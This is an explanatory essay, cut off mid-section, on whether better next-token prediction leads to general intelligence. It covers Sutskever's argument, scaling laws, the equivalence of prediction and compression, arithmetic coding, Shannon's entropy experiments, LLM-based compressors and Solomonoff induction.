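# Prediction as compression and the argument that better prediction leads to general intelligence

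## The argument that good enough prediction yields general intelligence

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of human writing, adjusting it to improve its predictions. Some researchers think that a model that predicts this writing well enough would be generally capable, a view referred to here as the sufficiency argument. They reason that human writing comes from people who think, want things and live in a world, so a model must represent both the people and the world to predict it that well.

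Its best-known advocate is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and in 2023 its chief scientist. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, he discussed it with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. A network that learns to predict the next word of internet text may look as if it picks up only correlations between words, Sutskever said in the transcript that Thompson (2023) published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. But to compress those correlations really well it has to learn some representation of the process behind the text, since "this text is actually a projection of the world." In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released twelve days later, he was blunter: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. (He was answering the suggestion that a predictor of human text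 can at best equal its authors.)

To make the claim intuitive, Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective promises to reveal who committed the crime and begins a sentence that ends with the culprit's name, which the reader has to predict. A reader who knows only which names tend to appear in the book can narrow the answer to the cast, but one who has followed the clues can do better. Sutskever argued that getting better at predicting such words means understanding more of the text.

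He also responded to the worry that text leaves too much out. Models trained only on text can still place red closer to orange than to blue. He said that visual facts slowly leak into what people write, and that a model can learn from trillions of words, while a person hears perhaps a billion in a lifetime.

Part of his confidence came from an experiment. In 2017 his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, 82 million of them according to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024). One unit inside the network tracked whether the review was favourable. Nobody had trained it to do this, but a reviewer's mood helps to predict the reviewer's next words. The network did recover a fact about the source of its text, though a modest one. Mood is close to a single number and affects almost every sentence of a review,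 whereas the murderer's identity takes a chain of inference to work out and helps mostly in predicting a few words.

### How developers train a language model

Models work with tokens, which are mostly words or chunks of words. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes to a lecture for mathematicians, splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of them for the word "echidna". When he wrote, Google found no page with the words "tickled an echidna", so a program that only counted which words have followed which would have had no data on that phrase. The same is true of most longer sequences, so a good predictor has to handle text that nobody has written before.

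Most current models predict the next token with a transformer, a type of neural network. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers that update each one using the tokens before it, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. What the layers compute depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them, which start out random. Each training step takes real text, checks what probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts all the parameters to raise that probability slightly. In an example Williamson borrows, a small transformer trained on Shakespeare produces noise after 200 steps and passable mock Shakespeare after 2,400.

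This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues text the way text of that sort usually continues. Williamson compares it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, liable to insult, lie or ramble about as often as the internet does. Developers then post-train the model by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards whatever scored well. Sutskever told Huang that post-training teaches no new knowledge and only communicates what people want the network to be. Researchers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set way of marking the answers. These tasks are called downstream tasks to distinguish them from the prediction task of pretraining.

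### Loss, entropy and the scaling law

The number that pretraining pushes down is the loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a source emits "yes" three times in four and "no" once in four, with no further pattern. Compare a model that has the odds right with one that gives both words even odds:

- right odds: 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits per token
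- even odds: 0.75 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit per token

The 0.81 bits are the entropy of the source, the uncertainty that not even a perfect predictor can remove. The remaining 0.19 bits are the second model's excess loss. In general the excess equals a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, the KL divergence, and it reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. (Since models chop text into tokens differently, researchers who compare them often divide by the number of characters and report bits per character.)

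Correctly predicting the murderer's name in the detective novel does little by itself to lower a model's average loss. A model with no idea which of ten suspects did it has a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on the name. A model that gives the right name a probability of 90 per cent has a loss of 0.15 bits, so solving the case saves a little over 3 bits. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is about 0.00003 bits per token. The true gain is larger, because following the plot also helps the model predict other parts of the book. Still, a model could come very close to the lowest possible loss without identifying the murderer.

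How low the loss goes depends mainly on size and data, and it does so with surprising regularity. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this scaling law to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, and should correspond to the entropy of the text. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. Both added losses shrink as N and D grow, while E stays the same.

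The constants need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the formula and got noticeably different values; the original team confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected law is

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Put those in and the loss comes out at about 1.97, which is 0.16 above the floor. With the original constants the floor is 1.69 and the excess about 0.23. So two fits to largely the same experiments disagree by nearly half about how far Chinchilla was from perfect prediction. Nobody has measured the floor directly. It is where the curve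 seems to be heading.

The law lets a developer estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Using ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, and so about a hundred times the computation, should reduce the loss from 1.97 to roughly 1.89. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula becomes less accurate the further one extrapolates it to larger training runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the law appears in models of a few million parameters only when the training settings are thoroughly tuned. They could not fit it reliably after trying 4 or 16 configurations at each model size, but got an accurate law with 256.

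The formula has no term for ability. A drop of 0.08 nats could reflect slightly better punctuation or the capacity to follow a proof, since both lower the same average, and whether it is worth a hundredfold increase in computation depends on which the model gains. Lower loss and higher ability often go together. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, but was trained on more data. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. But Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 per cent of downstream tasks improved reliably with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the problem partly to averaging the losses on individual tokens, which obscures the signal in them.

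*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a similar curve directly to benchmark accuracy, without using the loss. Its formula drops the irreducible term on the assumption that unlimited computation would bring perfect accuracy, which is already a good part of the sufficiency argument's conclusion.

### The five links

Sutskever's remarks run several claims together. Taken apart, the argument is a chain:

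1. Prediction is compression: a model that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits, and the reverse.
2. The best compression finds the regularities of the source, because every pattern a compressor misses costs it bits.
3. Low enough loss requires an internal model of the source, meaning the people who wrote the text and the world they wrote about.
4. That model can be used on new tasks, including tasks unlike anything in the training text.
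5. Scale lowers loss far enough for all this to happen.

Link 1 is mathematics. Link 2 is the idea behind Sutskever's compression theory of unsupervised learning, which is learning from data without labels. Most of the disagreement is about links 3 and 4. Link 5 depends on link 3 because "far enough" in link 5 means reaching the threshold that "low enough" refers to in link 3, and nobody knows what that threshold is.

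Defenders of link 3 usually pick a passage that can be predicted only by understanding it. Williamson uses a page from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry with one symbol hidden. Anyone used to mathematical prose can guess that the symbol stands for a point, but working out which point requires knowing some geometry and following the proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Their example is an interview in which a physics professor thinks before answering a student's question. They argue that an AI that could predict a novel answer of this kind would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

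That seems right, but it is only a claim about what excellent prediction of such passages would require. Training on average loss might never produce it. A network might instead find a simpler method that works on most pages and fails on the hard ones.

### A weak and a strong reading

People who argue about whether "prediction is enough" often mean different things. The weak claim is that prediction can produce understanding, so a network trained only to predict the next token may end up with a real model of some part of the world. A few clear cases would establish this. The strong claim is that prediction alone is enough for general intelligence. For that to be true, every step of the argument must hold across the whole range of human abilities, with no essential help from any other kind of training.

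Sutskever is often quoted for the strong reading, but his statements don't fully support it. In the same March 2023 interview, he told Patel it was "quite likely" that this exact paradigm would not be the final form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that its successor would probably combine it with older ideas. By November 2025, when he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, he had grown more doubtful. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and that models generalize "dramatically worse than people." His doubts concern links 4 and 5, and he still described pretraining data as the world projected by people onto text.

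Post-training makes the strong reading hard to test. In 2026 AI systems settled several open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Williamson also lists blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. These results are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on next-token prediction can only repeat their training data. But the leading systems have also been post-trained, and Williamson credits post-training with turning a raw predictor into something that can write working code and correct mathematics.

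In 2023 Sutskever said that post-training only drew out what the base model already had. If so, prediction could still account for the model's abilities, as the strong reading claims. Some evidence at the time supported him. According to The New Atlantis, GPT-4's base model scored 90 per cent on an economics exam and the post-trained version scored 77, though the two were about level over a broad set of tests. But in the 2025 interview Sutskever relayed reports that developers now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, which suggests that reinforcement learning teaches the model something new.

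Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes the strongest claim among current defenders. He proposes in *What is Intelligence?* (2025) that prediction and intelligence are the same thing, although he told MIT's Poggio Lab in 2026 that scaling up transformers alone will not solve some problems, such as long-term memory. Williamson defends the weak reading and holds that a system very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that prediction requires understanding, but add that modern models are no longer pure predictors after reinforcement learning. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that prediction describes how training shapes a model, not how the model works inside, just as evolution shaped human brains for reproduction but people also think about other things.

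By contrast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023, in a paper The New Atlantis quotes, that language models cannot understand because they lack world models, which contradicts link 3. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in 2025 that a language model does not predict what will happen next in the world, and so has no ground truth to learn from. The blog New Savanna objects to Sutskever's remark on the grounds that a machine whose only experience is a stream of tokens cannot get at the reality behind them.

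## How prediction and compression convert into each other

According to link 1, a good predictor of some kind of text is also a good compressor of it. Engineers convert a predictor into a compressor with arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s. It assigns each possible message an interval between 0 and 1 whose width equals the message's predicted probability, and stores the message as a binary fraction inside that interval. More probable messages have wider intervals, so they take fewer digits to store.

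Take the source from the previous section, which emits "yes" three times in four and "no" once in four, and a model that has these odds right. The message "yes, no, yes" narrows the line in three steps:

1. "Yes" gets the lower three quarters of the line and "no" the rest. The first word is "yes", so keep the interval from 0 to 0.75.
2. Split that interval in the same proportions. "No" gets the top quarter, from 0.5625 to 0.75. Keep it.
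3. Split again. "Yes" gets the lower three quarters, from 0.5625 to 0.703125. Keep it.

The final interval is 0.140625 wide, which is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75, the probability the model assigned to the whole message. Its midpoint in binary is 0.1010001, and the first four digits, 1010, are the code. Four digits are enough because every binary fraction that begins 0.1010 lies between 0.625 and 0.6875, which is inside the interval.

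A second copy of the model decodes the number by splitting the line in the same way. 0.625 falls in the "yes" part of the first split, the "no" part of the second and the "yes" part of the third. The file also has to mark where the message ends. A language model follows the same procedure, except that it calculates new probabilities at each step from all the text so far and divides the interval among perhaps 150,000 tokens instead of two words.

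*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives the standard rule for the number of digits, which is −log₂ Q rounded up, plus one, where Q is the probability the model gave to the message. Here −log₂ 0.140625 is 2.83, so the code has 3 + 1 = 4 digits. Rounding adds less than one bit, so the code is never longer than −log₂ Q + 2 bits. Four bits is a poor result for three yes-or-no answers, which can be written directly in three, but the overhead is at most two bits for the whole message, however long it is.

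### Why lower loss means a smaller file

The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so −log₂ Q is the sum of the model's losses on those tokens. Now average over the messages x that the source emits, with P as the source's true distribution:

$$\text{average length} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[-\log_2 Q(x)\right] + 2 \;=\; H(P) + KL(P\,\|\,Q) + 2$$

H(P) is the entropy of a whole message and KL(P‖Q) is the model's excess loss on it. No code that lets the decoder tell where each message ends can average fewer than H(P) bits, so the excess loss is, to within two bits, the storage that a worse model wastes. For 1,000 words from the yes-or-no source:

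| Model's probability for "yes" | Loss per word (bits) | Excess loss per word (bits) | Average file, at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (correct) | 0.81 | 0 | 814 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1,002 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.79 | 1,606 |

The last model has the odds backwards, so its file is much longer than the 1,000 bits that plain storage would take. By the same conversion, Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.97 nats per token means it could compress text like its training data to about 2.84 bits per token.

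### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a person as the predictor. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting spaces as letters. After a wrong guess, Shannon supplied the right letter and the subject moved on. In a typical run, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Most of the mistakes came at the start of words and syllables, where the text could continue in several ways.

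Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash in place of every letter the subject had guessed correctly. This reduced text keeps all the information in the original, because an identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses and could restore the passage by replacing each dash with a guess and copying the remaining letters. The twin would have to be "mathematically, not just biologically identical." Arithmetic coding likewise requires its two copies of the model to make identical predictions.

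In a second version the subject kept guessing until he hit the right letter, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses. Out of 102 letters the subject needed one guess for 79 and more than five for only eight. A sequence made up mostly of ones has low entropy, so the counts put limits on the entropy of English itself. Shannon could compare these with estimates from tables of letter frequencies:

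- all 26 letters equally likely: 4.70 bits per letter
- frequencies of single letters: 4.14
- frequencies of pairs of letters: 3.56
- frequencies of triples: 3.3
- statistics over about eight letters: roughly 2.3
- a person who has seen up to 100 letters: about 1

A guesser who has seen a few lines of text has less than half the uncertainty of one who has seen only eight letters. This gives the sufficiency argument some support, because spelling and common phrases can't account for much of the later reduction, and grammar and meaning presumably do. But the one-bit estimate comes from a small experiment. Shannon took his hundred short samples from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson, and he warned that the estimates become more erratic, and depend more on the type of text, as the context grows. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later simulated the game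 by computer and gave a range of 0.678 to 1.431 bits per character. It suggested a value below 1.1, which no language model had yet reached.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, put Chinchilla in the place of Shannon's subject and added an arithmetic coder. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla's training data were almost all text. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, leaving out the size of the model:

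| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla than its results table does, 43.4 per cent on images and 16.4 on speech. The transformer architecture alone doesn't explain Chinchilla's result, since the small transformer more than doubled the size of the images. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the regularities of a picture or recording from the part it has already processed, with no change to its parameters.

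It is unclear how general this result is. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested 14 open models on pictures and audio from the BBC, and none could compress either. The two teams used different models, material and ways of turning bytes into tokens, any of which could explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues also compressed text from every month between 2017 and 2023. The LLaMA models did markedly worse on news articles written after their training data ended, so some of a model's low loss on older text probably comes from having read that text, or text about the same events.

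The compressors of 2026 get similar results from much smaller models. In *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's size. It compressed pages from the Simple English Wikipedia to 0.88 bits per byte and source code to 0.58. The best conventional program they tried, xz, needed 2.41 and 1.38. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) used the same model to shrink a standard Wikipedia extract to about a seventh of its size. That extract uses Shannon's alphabet of 26 letters and a space, so the result, about 1.1 bits per character, can be compared with his estimate of about one. However, both teams tested on Wikipedia, which the model had very likely seen in training.

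Speed is the main obstacle to using these compressors. The decoder can't compute the odds for a token until it has recovered all the tokens before it, so it has to run the model once per token. Yan and colleagues' system decodes 43 kilobytes a second on a high-end graphics processor, while xz decodes 107 megabytes a second. Recovering six tokens per run nearly doubled the system's speed but doubled the size of the compressed Wikipedia files, because predictions made further ahead are less accurate.

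Like Shannon's identical twin, the decoder must make exactly the same predictions as the encoder, which is hard to guarantee in practice. The order of addition can change the result in the low-precision arithmetic that these models use, where (2048 + 1) − 2048 is 0 but 2048 + (1 − 2048) is 1. The encoder and decoder may therefore compute slightly different probabilities if they add numbers in different orders, and a single mismatch garbles everything after it. Yan and colleagues had to rewrite the model's basic operations so that they always add numbers in the same order.

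### Paying for the model

All these results leave out the size of the weights, the stored values of the model's parameters. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Including them brings the compressed size of a one-gigabyte file to about 14,000 per cent of the original. Smaller models have the same problem. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a model of 135 million parameters with several simpler predictors and compressed the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, a 152-kilobyte test file, to 0.918 bits per byte. The weights take up about 500 megabytes, over 3,000 times the size of the original text.

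This need not matter to an engineer. Yan and colleagues argue that a model which serves every file is part of the infrastructure, not part of any one file. But it does matter for the sufficiency argument, because a large enough network could reach zero loss on its training text by storing the text in its weights, and nobody would call that compression or understanding.

One answer is to count the weights in full as part of the compressed size. The two-part description length of some data is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data with the model's help. In Qin and Zhang's description (*Agentic System as Compressor*, 2026), recurring regularities go into the model, and whatever is peculiar to the sample goes into the second part. Memorizing then gains nothing, because it only moves bits from one part to the other. A big model needs a lot of data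 before it saves more bits than its weights take up. At the rates above, Chinchilla would overtake LZMA2 only after about 950 gigabytes of Wikipedia-like text. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers, where each dataset size had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters added more bits than they saved.

Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same short training program and the same random numbers, so their untrained networks are identical. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the untrained network's predictions, which takes many bits because the predictions are bad. The receiver decodes the batch. Both then train their networks on it, so the networks stay identical and get slightly better. The sender then encodes the next batch. By the end, the receiver has all the text and the trained model. The total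 compressed size is the length of the training program plus the sum of the losses on every token, each measured just before the network trained on that token.

The corrected scaling law from the previous section allows a rough comparison of the two methods on Chinchilla's training data. At the model's final loss, the 1.4 trillion tokens compress to about 500 gigabytes. The two-part method adds 140 gigabytes for the weights. The prequential method adds the training program, which is tiny by comparison, and the extra loss from earlier in training, which is only about 11 gigabytes under the law. The real figure would be higher, because the law describes finished training runs, and a network partway through a run predicts worse than a finished one that has seen the same data.

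Jack Rae, then at OpenAI, argued for this way of counting in a February 2023 seminar talk, "Compression for AGI". The abstract, which Fu (2023) circulated in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, describes foundation models as starting to confirm a hypothesis more than 70 years old, that statistical models which compress their data better also learn more. Prequential coding also provides a good answer to the charge that large models merely memorize. Each token is scored before the network trains on it, so memorizing it afterwards saves nothing unless the same passage appears again, as often happens on the web. Under this method, a model can count as a good compressor however large it is, although the receiver has to repeat the entire training run to read the file.

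### From compressor back to predictor

Turning a compressor into a predictor looks just as easy. Delétang and colleagues compressed the text so far, then compressed it again with each possible next symbol added. If a symbol increased the compressed length by k bits, they gave it a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. This turns even gzip into a predictor, though a weak one. When they used gzip and Chinchilla to fill in the missing halves of photographs, neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's output was much noisier.

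Part of the trouble comes from making predictions by comparing file lengths. Mazor and colleagues consider a source that emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, or odds of 3 to 2. Files have a whole number of bits, so comparing their lengths can produce odds of 1 to 1 or 2 to 1 but never 3 to 2. The resulting predictor is slightly wrong at every step, and the errors add up over the text.

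Mazor and colleagues' own conversion uses the code for complete messages and requires the compressor to be monotone, meaning that if one message comes before another in dictionary order, its code must too. Arithmetic coding is monotone because it arranges messages along the number line in dictionary order. Mazor and colleagues proved that link 1 holds in both directions for monotone compressors. A predictor with a total excess loss of δ bits yields a monotone compressor that averages at most δ + 2 bits above the entropy, and a monotone compressor that averages δ bits above the entropy yields a predictor with an excess loss of at most δ. Both conversions are efficient, meaning that their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the message length.

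We can convert a compressor into a predictive model by feeding random bits to its decoder. If a message has a code of k bits, the random bits begin with that code with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the decoder produces the message with at least that probability. If the model assigns each message the probability that the decoder produces it, its loss in bits on that message is at most the length of the code.

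Decoding random strings defines a probability distribution over whole messages, but a language model has to give probabilities for the next token. A token's probability is the share of all random strings that decode to messages beginning with the text so far plus that token, divided by the share that decode to messages beginning with the text so far. The strings that count toward each share could be scattered anywhere, and there are far too many strings to check one by one. But if the compressor preserves order, they form a single unbroken block, and a binary search quickly finds its two ends.

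Whether a better method could work without the order depends on cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given the output for a random input, no efficient algorithm can find any input that produces it, except with a probability that shrinks faster than one over any power of the input's length. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. An infinitely-often one-way function has to be hard to invert only for infinitely many input lengths, not for all large ones. Nobody has proved that either kind exists, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, but most cryptographers believe they exist, and modern encryption depends on it.

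Mazor and colleagues use a one-way function to build a source that is easy to compress but impossible to predict well. Cryptographers can turn a one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. Suppose, for example, that the source draws a random 1,000-bit seed and outputs the generator's 2,000-bit string followed by the seed. The compressor keeps only the seed, from which the decoder can recompute the first 2,000 bits. The compressed file is 1,000 bits long, which is exactly the entropy of the source.

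A next-bit predictor has to predict the generator's output first. To any efficient predictor those 2,000 bits look like coin tosses, so it loses about one bit on each, and its total loss is at least about twice the length of the compressed file. A predictor that did substantially better would be giving the generator's outputs higher probabilities than truly random strings usually get. It could then serve as an efficient test for telling the two apart, and by definition no such test exists. (Strictly, the result is about what happens as the seed gets longer.) Mazor and colleagues also show that if infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist, any efficient compressor can be converted into a predictor that is nearly as good.

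The obstacle is the combination of reading order and limited computing time. If the seed came first, a predictor could encode it in 1,000 bits and then calculate everything that follows. Shannon had noticed that a text has the same entropy backwards as forwards, and his subject guessed almost as well backwards, with 66 correct first guesses compared with 70 forwards. The seed source also has the same entropy in both directions, but predicting it takes more computation when the seed comes last. With unlimited time the gap would close, because valid code lengths can always be interpreted as probabilities, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Much of their survey is about how far such correspondences still hold when the algorithms have to be efficient. They also point out that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program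 that outputs a string, sets no limit on how long that program may run.

### What link 1 can support

The sufficiency argument requires only that a predictor can be converted into a compressor, which holds for every model to within two bits. Its defenders can therefore treat a drop in loss as a gain in compression, provided they account for the model by one of the two methods above. They cannot infer that a program could predict the next word just because it produces small files, unless the program is monotone or the source lacks the kind of structure that cryptographers exploit.

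Link 1 also doesn't depend on how a model arrives at its probabilities, because only the probabilities enter the formula. A system that reasons about the world and an enormous lookup table with the same probabilities would produce identical compressed files. Delétang and colleagues note that there is also no strong theoretical guarantee that a good compressor will generate good text, although the two usually go together in practice. When compressing, a model predicts each token from the true text so far, but when generating, it has to build on its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Chinchilla's continuations of photographs, for example, got worse as they got longer.

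## Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor

Link 2 of the argument is that the best compression of a text finds the regularities of its source. Real compressors find only some of them. For example, gzip detects repeated strings, but it can't exploit the fact that a file contains the digits of π. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that finds every regularity a computer program can express. Nobody can build it, but it makes link 2 precise enough to prove theorems about.

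### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The program runs on a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer given a description of it.

Jian Li's Tsinghua University lecture slides, *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, contrast three strings: "ab" repeated over and over, a jumble of letters and numbers, and the digits of π. A very short program can print a million letters of the first, and a short one can print a million digits of π, even though those digits look random. The shortest program for the jumble is little more than a copy of it. Most strings are like the jumble, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings has a program that saves more than ten bits.

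No ordinary compressor C can beat K by more than a fixed amount. A program that contains C's decoder and the compressed file will output x, so

$$K(x) \le |C(x)| + K(C) + \text{constant}$$

where |C(x)| is the size of the compressed file and K(C) is the length of the shortest program for C. The same reasoning applies to a change of machine. A program for one universal machine will run on another if it comes with an emulator, so the two machines' values of K differ by at most the length of an emulator, whatever the string. This is the invariance theorem. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* credits Solomonoff with proving it, and with introducing "Kolmogorov" complexity as an auxiliary idea in his theory of prediction. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, counts him, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin as independent founders of the field.

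No program can compute K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Adding a few hundred bits of code that checks every string in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million would give a program of less than 11,000 bits. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string.

### Predicting with every program at once

Rather than trust the single shortest program, Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, used them all and gave shorter ones more weight. In the modern version, which Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made rigorous, the probability of a string x is

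$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is the universal machine and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. (The sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to one that already prints x.) M(x) is also the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input is a series of coin tosses, as when random bits went into a decoder in the previous section. To predict the next symbol, divide M of the string with that symbol added by M of the string so far. This is Solomonoff induction.

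A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but a toy machine with three is enough to show how the weights work. Suppose the data so far are 01010101.

| Program | Bits needed to print the data | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 5 | 128/4096 | 0 |
| Print 01 four times, then only 1s | 12 | 1/4096 | 1 |
| Copy the input (a 4-bit instruction, then the symbols themselves) | 12 | 1/4096 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

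The weights add up to 130/4096. Programs that predict a 0 account for 128.5/4096, so the forecast for 0 is 98.8 per cent. The copying program started with twice the weight of the repeating program, 1/16 against 1/32, but its weight halves with every symbol it prints because each one requires another bit of input. The repeating program needs no further input, so its weight stays the same. If the ninth symbol is a 1, the predictor's loss on that symbol is 6.4 bits. The repeating program is then eliminated, and the second program in the table has two thirds of the remaining weight.

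### The bound on excess loss

Solomonoff's 1964 paper had few rigorous results, and the main theorem about his predictor came in 1978. Suppose the data come from a source with distribution μ, and that some program can turn coin tosses into data with this distribution. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. A series of coin tosses begins with that program with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and the tosses after it then produce x with probability μ(x). So

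$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

and, taking the negative logarithm of both sides,

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu)$$

The left side is the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor, and the first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that knew the source from the start. The difference is at most K(μ) bits, however long the text is. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe the source, the excess loss averages at most 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

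The forecasts also converge on the true probabilities. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) restates Solomonoff's bound for a binary source, which limits the expected sum of squared errors in the forecast probabilities to K(μ) × ln 2 / 2. For the 1,000-bit source, that is about 347, so the forecast can be off by ten percentage points or more at most about 35,000 times on average, even in an endless sequence. If the source is deterministic, like the digits of π, a bound in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* limits the total probability that the predictor ever gives to wrong symbols to K(μ) × ln 2, or 693 here. Marcus Hutter extended such results from bits to any finite alphabet in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* (2001), so they apply to tokens too.

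The bound may be weak for human writing because the source is so complicated. Nobody knows the source's K(μ), but if it were 140 gigabytes, the size of Chinchilla's weights, the bound would allow an average excess loss of 0.8 bits per token over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens. By the corrected scaling law, Chinchilla finished only about 0.23 bits per token above the floor.

Sterkenburg describes a better use of the same inequality, comparing Solomonoff's predictor with other predictors instead of with the source. The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program, on every sequence, whatever its source. One such computable predictor is a network like Chinchilla that trains as it reads, as in prequential coding. If the network's training program is a megabyte long, Solomonoff's predictor would do worse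 than the network by at most 0.000006 bits per token. The comparison also doesn't assume that human writing has a computable source, an assumption Sterkenburg considers hard to assess.

### Sutskever's theory of unsupervised learning

Sutskever applied these ideas to neural networks in *An Observation on Generalization*, a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. If a model has low error on the training examples, and there are more of them than the model has degrees of freedom, it is mathematically guaranteed to have low error on new examples from the same distribution. Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee. Developers train a network to predict words or pixels and hope it will get better at other tasks.

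His explanation starts with two files. X holds unlabelled data, such as ordinary text, and Y holds the data for the task the developer cares about. He compares their total size when compressed separately with their size when joined and then compressed. A good compressor uses patterns in X to shorten Y, so the joined file compresses to a smaller size, and the difference measures how much structure the two files share.

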